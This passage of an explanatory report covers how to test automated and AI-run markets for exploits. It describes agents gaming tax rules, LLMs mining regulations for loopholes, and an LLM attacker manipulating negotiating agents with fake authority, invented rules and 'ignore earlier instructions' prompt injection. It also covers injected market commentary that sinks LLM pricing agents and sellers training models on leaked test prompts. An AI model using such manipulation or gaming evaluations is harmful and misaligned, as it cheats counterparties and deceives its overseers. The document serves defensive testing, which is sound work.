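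Learning happens at two levels, as the agents adjust to the taxes and the planner adjusts to the agents. This is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. An agent that meets very high taxes early on may learn not to work. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents for 50 million steps without taxes and then for a billion steps with them, gradually raising the maximum rate from 10% to 100%. They also kept the planner's early choices close to random, so that the agents learned to respond to many different taxes before the planner began to optimise.

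A simpler economy, in which everyone makes a single decision, served as a check on the method. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax in such an economy, and the planner found almost the same rates. In the full economy with four agents, equality times total earnings was higher under the learned taxes than under Saez's formula, by 16% in the 2020 version and 12% in the 2021 version. With ten agents, it was 8.6% higher.

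### How the agents gamed the tax

High earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their total tax. This works when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 50 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 20 each year, or 40 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 100 in the second, it pays 20 on the first 50 coins and 5 on the rest, or 25 in total.

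If the two rates were swapped, the steady earner would pay 10 and the alternating earner would pay 25, so earners would have no reason to alternate. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. They did see it under Saez's formula and the learned taxes, which both charged a lower rate on some higher incomes.

When an agent games the tax, part of its saving comes from the other agents. If four agents share the revenue equally and one pays 15 coins less tax, each agent's share falls by 3.75 coins. The agent that gamed the tax ends up 11.25 coins ahead, and the other three lose 3.75 each.

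Zheng and colleagues measured the gaming by comparing the tax that agents paid with what they would have owed if they had earned their average income every year. The comparison shows that uneven incomes saved tax, but not that the agents made their incomes uneven for that reason, since a builder can have good and bad years anyway. A tester could train a second group of agents under a flat tax, where the timing of income doesn't change the total bill. If the second group's incomes varied just as much, the first group's tax saving would be accidental.

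### Whether the gaming is an exploit

Whether the gaming counts as an exploit depends on which tax the agents faced. Saez's formula assumes that people earn and pay tax only once. Moving income between years lies outside that model, so agents who did this were exploiting the formula. The learned planner trained alongside agents who were already moving income, so training would have tended to find any other rates that discouraged gaming and raised welfare. The learned tax therefore takes the gaming into account, although no person decided that it should.

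Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the learned tax raised welfare despite the gaming. But they compared it with other taxes, at least one of which the agents also gamed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gaming reduced welfare. A tester could tax each agent on its average income over all ten years, which removes the benefit of alternating between high and low incomes, then retrain the agents and the planner and measure the change in welfare. Without that experiment, the test report should list the gaming as a known behaviour whose effect on welfare hasn't been measured. The report should also mention that the gaming benefits high earners, since the planner's aim was partly to reduce inequality.

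### Training a rule against the worst plausible behaviour

A tax that works well on the agents it trained with may fail on others. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues tested the AI Economist's taxes on agents that valued extra coins differently or acted more randomly than those in training. The learned taxes produced less welfare than no taxes when $\eta$, which sets how quickly extra coins lose value to an agent, was 0.27 instead of the 0.23 used in training.

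Their remedy is to train the planner against the most damaging behaviour that agents might plausibly choose. Behaviour counts as plausible if no agent could gain more than a set amount, $\varepsilon$, by switching to something else on its own. The planner looks for the rule that solves

$$\max_{\text{rule}}\;\;\min_{x:\;\mathrm{rgt}_i(x)\le\varepsilon\ \text{for all }i}\;W(\text{rule},x),$$

where $x$ is the agents' joint behaviour, $W$ is welfare, and $\mathrm{rgt}_i(x)$ is what agent $i$ could gain by switching.

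Suppose that under one tax, steady work gives a worker a utility of 10 and produces welfare of 100, alternating gives 9.8 and produces 60, and barely working gives 7 and produces 20. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, the planner expects welfare of 100 and ignores the realistic possibility that the worker alternates by mistake. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the worker might alternate, so the planner has to plan for 60 and would prefer another tax that guaranteed 80. If $\varepsilon$ is 4, the planner has to plan for 20, which means guarding against a worker who gives up 3 units of utility just to reduce welfare, though few people would do that.

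Nobody can list every plausible behaviour in a simulation this complex, so the method trains the agents to find a bad one. Each agent's reward becomes

$$\frac{\lambda_i u_i-W}{1+\lambda_i},$$

which pays it for its own utility and for lowering welfare. If an agent is giving up more than $\varepsilon$, its $\lambda_i$ should rise so that it attends more to its own interests. If it is giving up less, $\lambda_i$ should fall so that it does more damage. The published pseudocode moves $\lambda_i$ the opposite way, apparently because of a sign error, so anyone who reimplements the method should check this step.

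The table shows welfare under each tax. The familiar agents have an $\eta$ of 0.23.

| Tax | Familiar agents | $\eta$ = 0.11 | $\eta$ = 0.19 | $\eta$ = 0.27 | More random | Much more random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
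| Trained against the worst case | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

Zhao and colleagues report a welfare gain of up to 15%, which matches the gain over having no taxes when the agents are familiar (375 against 326). Compared with the original AI Economist, worst-case training prevented a serious failure when $\eta$ was 0.27, raising welfare by 33%, but changed welfare by no more than 3% elsewhere. Saez's formula did even better at that value. In one case, the tax from Zhao and colleagues scored 164, with a standard error of 9, against 189 for the best tax, which contradicts their claim that it was within a standard error of the best on every type of agent.

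### Rules written in words

Most market rules are text rather than numbers, and a language model can search text for loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with later amendments removed. A language model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. A second model translates the plan into actions from a hidden list and works out the score. Training rewards plans that score well. After each round, the system adds a clause banning every loophole that worked, and later plans must obey it.

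One set covers airline tickets and rewards a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model proposed booking a flight that continued beyond the destination, if that was cheaper, and getting off at the stopover. It also advised taking only hand luggage and keeping the booking off any frequent-flyer account. This one plan matched nine of the ten amendments that Liu and colleagues had removed.

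Across the real regulations, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that the amendments closed. The same model found 54% when it wrote as many plans without training, so it had most of the ability before training. On the invented rules, training raised the share from 44% to 52% in realistic settings but lowered it from 61% to 52% in fictional worlds. A tester could reasonably begin by sampling plans from an untrained model, which takes much less compute.

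Banning each loophole did not make the rules safe. Liu and colleagues ran five sets of rules for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept accumulating even though the best scores came early. Later plans often kept the old trick and changed the wording to fit the newest clause, because many clauses banned the plan as written without removing the incentive behind it.

Another approach is for regulators to act on harm even when nobody has broken a rule. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated 80 firms learning how close to a legal limit to operate. Adding randomised audits and an "outcome guardrail", which lets the regulator step in when it detects harm, reduced a harm index from 0.202 to 0.177 without more audits. Most of the reduction came from the guardrail, since harm was 0.197 without it and 0.179 without the randomisation. The share of firms using strategies near the limit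 fell only from 87% to 80%.

For markets of AI agents, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose a loop in which one language model writes the rules and another looks for the most damaging way to exploit them. A simulation measures the loss. A third model then identifies the sentence that made the attack possible and suggests an edit. Before accepting the edit, the system reruns every attack $\phi$ that has worked in the past and requires

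$$L(M_{k+1},\phi)\le L(M_k,\phi)+\varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the loss under version $k$ of the rules, $M_k$. This condition can let old attacks creep back. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 dollar, an attack could cost a dollar more after each edit and 20 dollars more after 20 edits. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one would prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues propose the loop but have not yet measured how well it works. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports results from a simulated market in which language-model agents traded under a mediation rule. Repeatedly improving the attacker's instructions produced a conversational attack that cut utility by 13.3% but did not make the market collapse.

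### How these tests can mislead

An unrealistic simulator can make an attack look easier or harder than it is. In the AI Economist, an agent earns the same amount per house however many it builds at once, so it can save up materials and do most of its building in the next tax year without getting a lower price. A real builder who did this would probably lose customers, so the simulation may exaggerate tax gaming. But the agents valued a reward about 18% less if it came a full tax year later, so more patient agents might have gamed the tax more. *LLM Economist* (2025), which uses language models as taxpayers, leaves out trade and keeps everyone's skills fixed, so nobody can respond to a tax by learning a better-paid job. A tester should vary doubtful assumptions like these one at a time and check whether the exploit is still profitable.

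If the agents find nothing, they may not have trained for long enough. He suspects this happened with a simulated regulator that learned by trial and error and kept changing its rules. To check the training, a tester can write a simple attack by hand and compare its profit with the trained agent's. In the budget example, a script that always bids 99 cents earns Ann 24 dollars. If the trained agent earns only 8 dollars, it has missed this attack, and its failure to find others is very weak evidence that none exist. The tax with rates of 40% and 10% would allow a similar check, because the saving from alternating is known in advance.

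Agents may also exploit the simulator instead of the rule, and a flaw in the simulator can make agents appear to be gaming the rule when they aren't. In an early version of his model, He found that reducing the noise in the regulator's measurements could make firms appear to cluster near the limit even though their behaviour hadn't changed. He fixed this by modelling what firms did separately from what the regulator measured.

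Liu and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their language-model simulator. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of the sampled translations from plans into actions. The trained model also couldn't reliably predict which of two plans would score higher, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that it was exploiting the rules rather than the simulator's preferences. That evidence is fairly weak, because training can fit plans to a simulator without teaching the model to predict scores. A better check would be to try the attack on a copy of the live software or on a second, independently written simulator.

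The hardest problem to notice is that agents may lack actions available to real people. The AI Economist defines income as the change in an agent's coins, so agents cannot hide income, split it with a second account or move it abroad. The firms in He's simulation choose from seven strategies that he wrote, so they cannot invent new ones. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) collected 36 real US tax schemes and found that 21 relied on clever readings of legal texts, which economic models rarely capture.

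Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, criticise simulations like the AI Economist for leaving out such tactics. They turned laws on company structure and patent licensing into actions that a search program could combine. Every structure they compared did business in the same countries, so a neutral tax system would have left them all with similar profits. Instead, some kept far more than others, and the most profitable group relied heavily on two provisions of Dutch law. From this, the researchers identified the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax. They had chosen the laws with that scheme in mind, so the result shows that a search can find a loophole when the simulator includes the right actions, but not that it can identify missing ones.

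Human players can help find loopholes that simulated agents miss. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues paid people to play a version of their game, and some players blocked rivals' access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners. The agents had not learned to do this. Zheng and colleagues think this was partly because they had switched off trading for the human players, who then had less reason to let rivals gather. They also excluded 14 of the 125 games for very low total earnings, after finding that some players had lost their connection or had not moved. The excluded games may have included those in which blocking worked best, so a tester looking for exploits should examine low-earning games first.

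Language models can also suggest actions missing from the simulator. In experiments by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview devised a tax strategy that appeared to be new and workable. But when the researchers altered the 36 known schemes so that each would clearly fail, three leading models of mid-2025 still judged between 12 and 20 of them viable. An expert therefore has to check each suggestion before the tester adds it to the simulator and retrains the agents.

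## Testing markets in which language models set prices or judge reports

When a language model carries out the rule, nobody can list every possible action, because any text that reaches the model can be one. On the shopping site, an advertiser can word its advert however it likes to seek a higher relevance score. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{80}$ possible 20-word adverts.

The search for false bids is hard to apply to text, because an outsider can't raise or lower a sentence slightly as they could a bid. Regret is also hard to define, since an opening offer or a sales pitch has no single truthful version. A language model may also answer the same message differently each time, so a single successful exploit could be luck.

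### Letting another model look for profitable messages

A tester can have a second language model write the messages and keep the ones that make money. Wang and colleagues call this "profit-driven red teaming" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They adapted a search method that other researchers had designed to get models to break their safety rules.

1. Write a starting prompt that gives the attacker the rules of the game and its own private value, and tells it to earn as much as it can.
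2. Generate three variations on each prompt in the pool.
3. Play each variation several times against the agent under test, which stays the same throughout.
4. Score each variation by the attacker's average profit.
5. Keep the four best and go back to step 2, for five rounds in all.
6. Play the winning prompt and the starting prompt 20 more times each, and compare their profits.

In symbols, the search looks for

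$$\phi^\star \in \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[s_{\text{att}}(\phi,\pi)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the attacker's prompt, $\pi$ is the agent under test and $s_{\text{att}}$ is the attacker's profit in one game.

With four prompts in the pool, a full search tries about 60 variations, so failing to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists. The extra games in step 6 matter because the best of a dozen noisy averages is partly due to luck. The published algorithm keeps only each round's new variations, so a tester should save the best prompt found so far, since one bad round could lose a good attack.

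The method works only if a computer can calculate what each participant earned. Wang and colleagues used four games, each with at most ten turns.

| Game | Rules |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Two players split 100. A deal costs each of them 30, and no deal pays nothing. |
| First-price auction | Each bidder values the item at 30 and makes one sealed bid. |
| Trade | A buyer values a good at 80, and the seller's cost is 40. They negotiate a price. |
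| Public project | The project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. Each secretly commits an amount, and gets it back if the total is below 100. |

In the bargaining game, a deal leaves the players 100 − 60 = 40 to share after costs, so an even split gives each a profit of 20. If the attacker's profit is above 40, the target must have lost money, although it would have lost nothing by refusing the deal. For example, if the attacker gets 95 of the 100 and each player pays costs of 30, the attacker makes a profit of 65 and the target loses 25.

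GPT-5.2 played the attacker against six different models. The table gives average profits in the bargaining game. The last two columns show the target's profit against the attacker that the search produced, first with the target's original prompt and then after "hardening", which adds rules to that prompt to make the target more resistant.

| Target | Attacker, before search | Attacker, after search | Target, original | Target, hardened |
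|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, every target got roughly an even split. A tester who stopped there would have passed all six.

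The attacker's and target's average profits should add up to 40 if every game ends in a deal, and they do for the first five models. For GPT-5.2 they add up to only 26. That would fit 13 deals in 20 games, although Wang and colleagues don't say so and the two figures may come from different games. If there were 13 deals, GPT-5.2 lost an average of about 20 per deal. The attacker's average of 39.10 doesn't reveal such losses because it is below 40, so a tester should also report how often the target lost money.

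The search raised the attacker's profit against all six models in the other games too. These are the figures for two of the targets.

| Game | GPT-OSS-120B: before | GPT-OSS-120B: after | GPT-5.2: before | GPT-5.2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | 12.20 | 29.15 | 7.62 | 16.80 |
| Trade | 29.10 | 60.26 | 17.85 | 36.75 |
| Public project | 14.50 | 70.00 | 16.50 | 31.30 |

A profit of 70 in the public project means GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 every time for something worth 70 to it. In the auction, the attacker must nearly always win with a bid close to zero to average a profit of 29.15.

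### The tactics it found

Nobody told the attacker which tactics to try. In many messages it posed as an authority, such as an auditor, a compliance office or the software running the game, and invented rules, such as a cap on the target's bid or a penalty for haggling. Other messages confused the target about which share of the split was its own. The rest were closer to ordinary hard bargaining. The attacker opened with an extreme offer, gave a short list of bad options, invented a deadline, or suggested that both sides bid modestly and then bid higher itself.

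Wang and colleagues write that the attacker did not rely mainly on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model in text that it should treat only as information. Yet several of their categories of the attacker's messages are prompt injection, including orders to ignore earlier instructions. The categories show which tactics appeared in the games, not how much each one earned. A filter for hidden instructions would probably stop some of the attacks, but it would not be designed to catch a false deadline.

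### Hardening the agent

To harden each target without retraining it, Wang and colleagues picked the games in which the target had lost money. In the auction, where this test doesn't work, they picked the games in which the attacker earned at least 25. They showed these games to the target model, had it summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the list at the top of its prompt.

All six models then made an average profit in the bargaining game, but none came near the 20 they would get from an even split. GPT-OSS-120B's average of 7 might mean that it took a poor deal every time, or that it got an even split in about a third of the games and walked away from the rest. The test report should include the share of games that end in a deal, to distinguish these cases. An agent that refuses every deal never loses money, so the hardened agent should also play honest opponents.

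A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues tested the hardened models mainly against the same attacker whose games had supplied the rules. They also mention preliminary tests against attackers that searched again after the hardening. Most models held up and a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair, but they give no figures. Until a new search has failed against a hardened model, the improvement shows only that the model resists one attacker.

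Ordinary software could prevent the worst bargaining losses without relying on the model's judgement. A program that rejected any split giving the target less than 30 would have blocked every losing deal, whatever the attacker wrote. It would still let the attacker take 70 and leave the target with no profit, so the tester would need the search as well.

### Moving a price without giving an instruction

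An attacker may be able to move a price without negotiating. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, changed how market data appeared to a pricing agent but never told it what to charge. They imagine a firm influencing its rival's market data supplier, but don't claim that anyone has done this in a real market.

In the main simulation, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 dollar to make. A language model sets each firm's price for 300 rounds, and sees the prices and its own profits from the last five. Firm $i$ sells to a share

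$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}}$$

of potential customers, where $p_i$ is its price. The agents receive this formula. If both firms compete in the way economic theory predicts, they charge 1.47 dollars and each earns 22 cents per potential customer. If they act as a cartel, they charge 1.92 dollars and earn 34 cents.

Lee and Park made three kinds of edit to one firm's data:

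- **Format.** The rival's price appears as "147 cents" or in words instead of as 1.47. A few of these edits also add or remove digits, so they change the information slightly.
- **Order.** The firms appear in a different order.
- **Commentary.** One extra sentence describes the market, for example by saying that it is stagnating and demand is weakening.

The commentary had the largest effect. The table shows the results after the sentence about stagnation. Profits are in cents per potential customer, converted from Lee and Park's profit index and averaged over both firms and the last 50 rounds. The last two columns show the results with a defence added.

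| Model | No edit | With commentary | Commentary deleted | Limits on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 1 | 23 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 0 | 29 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 18 | 29 | 10 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 21 | −22 | 26 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9 | −23 | 20 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | −21 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2 | −6 | 6 | 1 |

One sentence removed almost all of GPT-4o's profit. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The sentence cost the Qwen models 8 cents at 7 billion parameters, 16 at 14 billion, 5 at 32 billion and 4 at 72 billion, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 22 cents. Both firms would lose that much if they sold at about 57 cents, a little over half of what the product costs them. Most of the tested models are older, so a tester would have to repeat the experiment on whichever model the market uses.

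Any added text might have affected the agents, so Lee and Park also tested neutral sentences on three models. None of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant change, whereas the sentence about stagnation significantly lowered profits in all three. But GPT-4o-mini's profit fell to about 1 cent when the sentence said that demand was steady, so a response to bad news can't be the whole explanation.

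The evidence for format and order effects is less convincing than the evidence for the commentary, which produced large losses in both the main and control experiments. Format edits raised Llama-3.1 8B's average profit by about 15 cents and order edits by 11. But the same model with no edits earned 9 cents in the main experiment and 31 in the control experiment, although the two appear to use the same settings. That unexplained 22-cent difference is larger than either effect.

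It is also unclear who would profit from such an attack. When the targeted firm changed its price, its rival followed with a change 83–99% as large, so a firm that sabotaged a competitor this way would lower its own prices too. It might accept lower prices if it expected to outlast the competitor. A large customer who could plant the commentary would benefit immediately.

The first defence in the table deletes the commentary before the agent sees it. This worked well, but the cleaning program had been given the label to look for, and real market commentary is sometimes true and useful. The second keeps the price at or above cost, within 15% of the last price, and between $1 and $2.50. It stopped the small models from selling at a loss but left them with hardly any profit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with it than without it. Lee and Park also trained simple classifiers on four models' internal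 activity to detect edited data, with perfect accuracy in the cases they could check. The classifiers don't help much with commentary, because detecting a gloomy sentence doesn't show whether the gloom is justified.

### Keeping a paid report away from its own verdict

A different problem arises when a language model judges reports and its judgement decides what the reporter earns. Suppose the shopping site pays an inspector to say whether a new seller's goods are genuine. A language model reads the report and decides whether to admit the seller. A month later, the model decides whether the report was right, and if so the inspector earns 1 dollar. The report should influence the first decision, because the site is paying for it to do so. But if the model rereads the report before the second decision, a persuasive report may earn the dollar even if it is false.

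Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes separating the two. A paid report may influence the decision, but it must not influence the label that determines its own payment. In the example, the label is the verdict that the report was right or wrong. Complete separation can be expensive, so Della Penna works out how much influence a mechanism can tolerate. Honest reporting remains the best choice if

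$$m > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

- $m$ is the truthful margin: the least by which an honest report out-earns a dishonest one, on average, when the label comes from a reference process that never sees the paid report.
- $D$ is the most the inspector could gain outside the payment by swaying the decision, for example through a bribe from the seller.
- $L$ is the label's greatest possible effect on the payment. If the payment ranges from 0 to 1 dollar, $L$ is 1.
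- $\varepsilon$ is the leakage: the largest difference between the actual and reference processes in the probability of any verdict, when the decision and all other evidence stay the same.

With $L = 1$, $D = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $0.05 + 2 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 0.25$. An honest report must therefore earn over 25 cents more than a dishonest one under the reference process.

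Suppose the reference process would accept an honest report 80% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time, so $m$ is 0.30. At worst, leakage lowers the acceptance rate for honest reports to 70% and raises the rate for dishonest ones to 60%. An honest report then earns 70 cents on average, and a dishonest one earns 60 cents plus the 5-cent bribe, so honesty is still more profitable. If the reference process accepted 60% of dishonest reports, $m$ would be 0.20. Leakage could then make the two reports equally likely to be accepted, and the bribe would make lying more profitable.

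The factor of 2 is necessary even if no report ever sways the judge. Suppose the goods are equally likely to be genuine or fake, and the inspector has no information and gets 1 dollar for matching the judge's verdict. If the judge's verdict is "genuine" 60% of the time regardless of the report, reporting "genuine" earns 0.60 dollars on average and reporting "fake" earns 0.40. The judge's rate is off by only 0.1, but the payments differ by 0.20 dollars, so inspectors will learn to report the judge's more frequent verdict.

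Higher pay can outweigh a bribe but not leakage. If the site multiplies the payment by $c$, the condition becomes $c(m - 2L\varepsilon) > D$. When $m$ is 0.22, any $c$ above 2.5 is enough. When $m$ is 0.15, $m - 2L\varepsilon$ is negative, so no multiplier satisfies the condition, and higher pay also increases the reward for manipulation.

If the site audits a random share $p$ of reports using the reference process, leakage falls to $(1-p)\varepsilon$. In the example where $m$ is 0.20, auditing just over a quarter of reports makes honest reporting more profitable than misreporting again. The inspector must not be able to predict or influence which reports the site audits.

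**Other people's reports** can supply a label with no direct leakage. Suppose 11 inspectors are each right 70% of the time, and each earns a dollar for agreeing with the majority of the other ten. An honest inspector earns about 32 cents more on average than one who lies. If each instead earned a dollar when the group's overall verdict was right, one report would change that verdict only when the other ten split evenly, about 10% of the time. The average gain from honesty would be at most 10 cents, and with 51 inspectors it would be below a fifth of a cent. However, scoring people against one another fails if they collude or if one agent runs several accounts.

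To measure leakage, a tester can hold the decision and the other evidence fixed, replace the paid report with a different one or a blank, and record how often the verdict changes. If the judge accepts 70% of cases with the report and 60% with a blank, the leakage relative to the blank is at least 0.1, ignoring sampling error. Like a search for false bids, this test gives only a lower limit.

An upper limit on leakage has to come from the design. Differential privacy guarantees that changing the report multiplies the probability of any verdict by at most $e^{\delta}$, so the leakage relative to a blank report is at most $1-e^{-\delta}$. Keeping this bound below 0.1 requires $\delta$ below about 0.105. The noise that achieves this also makes verdicts less accurate, which reduces $m$.

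The report can still influence the verdict when separate model calls produce the decision and the verdict. The second call may receive a summary based on the report, and Della Penna cites evidence that language models favour text they recognise as their own. Testing each part of the verdict separately can also miss leakage. Suppose one check passes or fails with equal probability, and a second check gives the same result for one version of the report and the opposite result for another. Each check looks random on its own, but comparing them reveals which version the inspector sent. The tester therefore has to test the final verdict.

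These results are theorems. Della Penna suggests experiments to test them but reports none, so nobody yet knows typical values of $\varepsilon$ for real language-model judges.

### What happens when the test prompts leak

Hidden tests can also supply a label that the paid party doesn't control, as long as they stay hidden. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM eBay*, designed a market for language models that sellers have trained to write in a particular style. Buyers want a model whose style is close to their own, because it needs less further training. Each seller describes its model's style as a list of numbers, $\hat v$. The platform runs secret prompts through the model and measures the style of its answers, $y$. For each sale at price $p$, the seller receives

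$$T = p + 0.6\,p\,\max\big(2\langle \hat v, y\rangle - \|\hat v\|^2,\; -0.2\big).$$

The first expression inside the brackets is highest on average when the claim matches what the platform expects to measure. The −0.2 limits how much a seller can lose from a noisy measurement.

Suppose the price is 10 dollars, the measurement is exact, and style lists are scaled to length 1. An honest seller scores 1 and receives 16 dollars. A seller whose claim is 0.5 away from the truth scores $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and receives 14.50 dollars, so lying costs 1.50 dollars per sale. The lie is profitable only if it attracts enough extra buyers to make up for that loss.

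If some prompts leak, the seller can train its model to answer them in the claimed style. Shen and colleagues represent this by replacing the measurement with

$$y_{\text{leak}} = (1-\ell)\,y + \ell\,\hat v,$$

where $\ell$ is the leaked share. In the example, a leak of one half cuts the cost of lying to 75 cents per sale, and a complete leak cuts it to nothing.

The simulation had 50 sellers and 500 buyers, with 40% of the sellers willing to exaggerate. Without a leak, the average distance between claimed and true style was 0.015. It stayed below 0.03 with up to a quarter of the prompts leaked, then rose to 0.16 with half leaked and 0.51 with three quarters leaked. With three quarters leaked, buyers got 61% of the benefit they would have got from knowing every model's true style, compared with 96% without a leak.

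Shen and colleagues programmed the simulated sellers to exaggerate more as the leak grows, not to work out their best lie, so the apparent safety of a 25% leak is partly an assumption. In another of their simulations, sellers who fully controlled the measurement left buyers with 69% of the possible benefit, more than the 61% above, even though complete control ought to be worse for buyers than a partial leak. The figures evidently depend on how much lying each simulation assumes. A better test would let a trained adversary choose both the claim and the model's behaviour.

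Sellers might also learn about the test without a leak. The platform publishes the average of the claimed and measured styles, so a seller can double that average and subtract its own claim to recover the measurement. Shen and colleagues study a market in which each seller lists once. If sellers could list again, they could adjust their models and see how the measurement changed.

Shen and colleagues recommend fresh prompts for each round, different prompts for different sellers, and later checks with unseen prompts. Using fewer prompts would take less computation but be less accurate. In their check on real models, selecting by measured style gave the same choice as selecting by the sellers' actual training data in 7 of 30 cases with five prompts and in 23 of 30 cases with 25 prompts.

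### Testing the shopping site's relevance score

The shopping site's relevance score combines several of these problems. A reasonable test would go as follows.

1. List all the outside text that can reach the model, including product names, customer reviews and data from suppliers.
2. Take a few hundred honest adverts and make copies that give the same facts in a different order, format or tone. Make other copies with a neutral sentence added. Score every copy about 20 times, and score the originals in two separate runs to see how much the results vary by themselves.
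3. Run the profit search with a current model as the attacker, starting from several different prompts. Reward it for the value of the slots it wins minus what it pays, because a high relevance score earns nothing by itself.
4. Have people read the most profitable adverts. An advert that earns more because it describes the product better is behaviour the site wants. One that earns more by claiming a false endorsement, or by addressing the model instead of the shopper, is an exploit.
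5. Compare the scores with something the advertiser can't write, such as purchases and returns from a random sample of visitors. If rewriting an advert raises its score without changing what shoppers do, the advert is influencing its own label.
6. Put fixed limits outside the model where possible, such as a cap on how much the score can change a payment. A smaller effect on the payment means a smaller $L$, so the same leakage does less damage.
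7. Harden the model's prompt and run the search again from the beginning. Check that honest adverts still get the scores they deserve.
8. Keep some of the test adverts secret from everyone who writes or tunes the prompt, and replace them once anyone has used them to make a repair.

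## Exploits of automated markets with real money

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulations. Where attackers have exploited automated markets for large sums, people had usually written the market's rules, rather than software learning them. Those cases are still useful for testing learned mechanisms, because the attackers had months to experiment and a strong reason to look where the designers had not.

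### JPMorgan and the price of electricity

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the state's wholesale electricity market. Each day, power plants submit prices for the next day, and software picks which plants will run. A second, real-time market adjusts their output shortly before delivery. People wrote all the market's formulas, so its rules were automated but not learned.

The market price may not cover a plant's costs of starting up and running at its lowest level, so CAISO tops up the plant's earnings when they fall short of its bid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the market, and its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which settled its case against JPMorgan, gives a simple example. If a plant bids 50 dollars per megawatt-hour and the market price is 30, CAISO pays it another 20. The top-up depends on the bid, not on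 actual costs, and a plant could bid up to twice its estimated costs for running at its lowest level. The rule was designed for owners who would bid in good faith to make money at market prices.

JPMorgan controlled two gas-fired units at Huntington Beach that cost about $45 per megawatt-hour to run, while the market price averaged $30 to $35. The units rarely ran, and they lost money for the first eight months of 2010. JPMorgan changed its bids that September.

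1. For the first 91 megawatt-hours from one unit, it asked about 90 dollars each, which was twice the estimated cost.
2. For anything above that, it bid minus 30 dollars, which means it offered to pay CAISO to take the power. This lowered the unit's average price. If the unit had offered another 130 megawatt-hours on those terms, the average would have been about 19 dollars, so the unit would have looked cheap to the software.
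3. In the real-time market, it bid slightly more than the going price. The software then often told the unit to drop back to its lowest level, so the unit never had to produce the cheap power.
4. CAISO still owed 90 dollars for each of the first 91 megawatt-hours. Dropping to the lowest level also set one factor in the top-up formula to zero, with the result that JPMorgan collected the full 90 dollars as a top-up and kept its market revenue for the same power.

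On 22 September 2010, one of the units lost $34,605 at market prices but received a top-up of $159,987, for a net profit of $125,382. By the end of March 2011, the two units had lost $7.6 million at market prices but made $27 million after top-ups. An internal spreadsheet projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the approach worked at every one of JPMorgan's Californian plants.

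FERC's staff identified 12 such strategies in California and the Midwest. These are some of the others.

| When and where | Bids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010, Midwest | After winning the last four hours of a day, raised the next day's price from 80 to 1,000 dollars and the plant's minimum running time from 4 hours to 20 | Would have earned about 2.5 million dollars for 123,000 dollars of gas, but a human operator stepped in |
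| January 2011, California | Accepted any price every third hour, and asked 73 to 98 dollars in between | Plants can't change output instantly, so the software kept them running and paid the high price in between |
| February 2011, Midwest | Alternated low and high prices every hour | The software blocked the top-ups, and JPMorgan lost 139,000 dollars that day |
| April to June 2011, California | Bid minus 30 dollars late in the evening and 999 dollars for the two hours after midnight | Received 999 dollars while the plants wound down, when the market price was about 12 |

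The midnight strategy worked because the software chose plants one day at a time. It committed CAISO to running a plant late on the first day before it had the plant's prices for the second day. Each day's choice was sensible given the bids available, much as each auction in the earlier budget example had zero regret.

FERC's staff also found that JPMorgan could usually predict the software's decisions because it had tried bids and watched how the software responded. This was roughly a black-box search done by hand, and the $139,000 loss was part of its cost.

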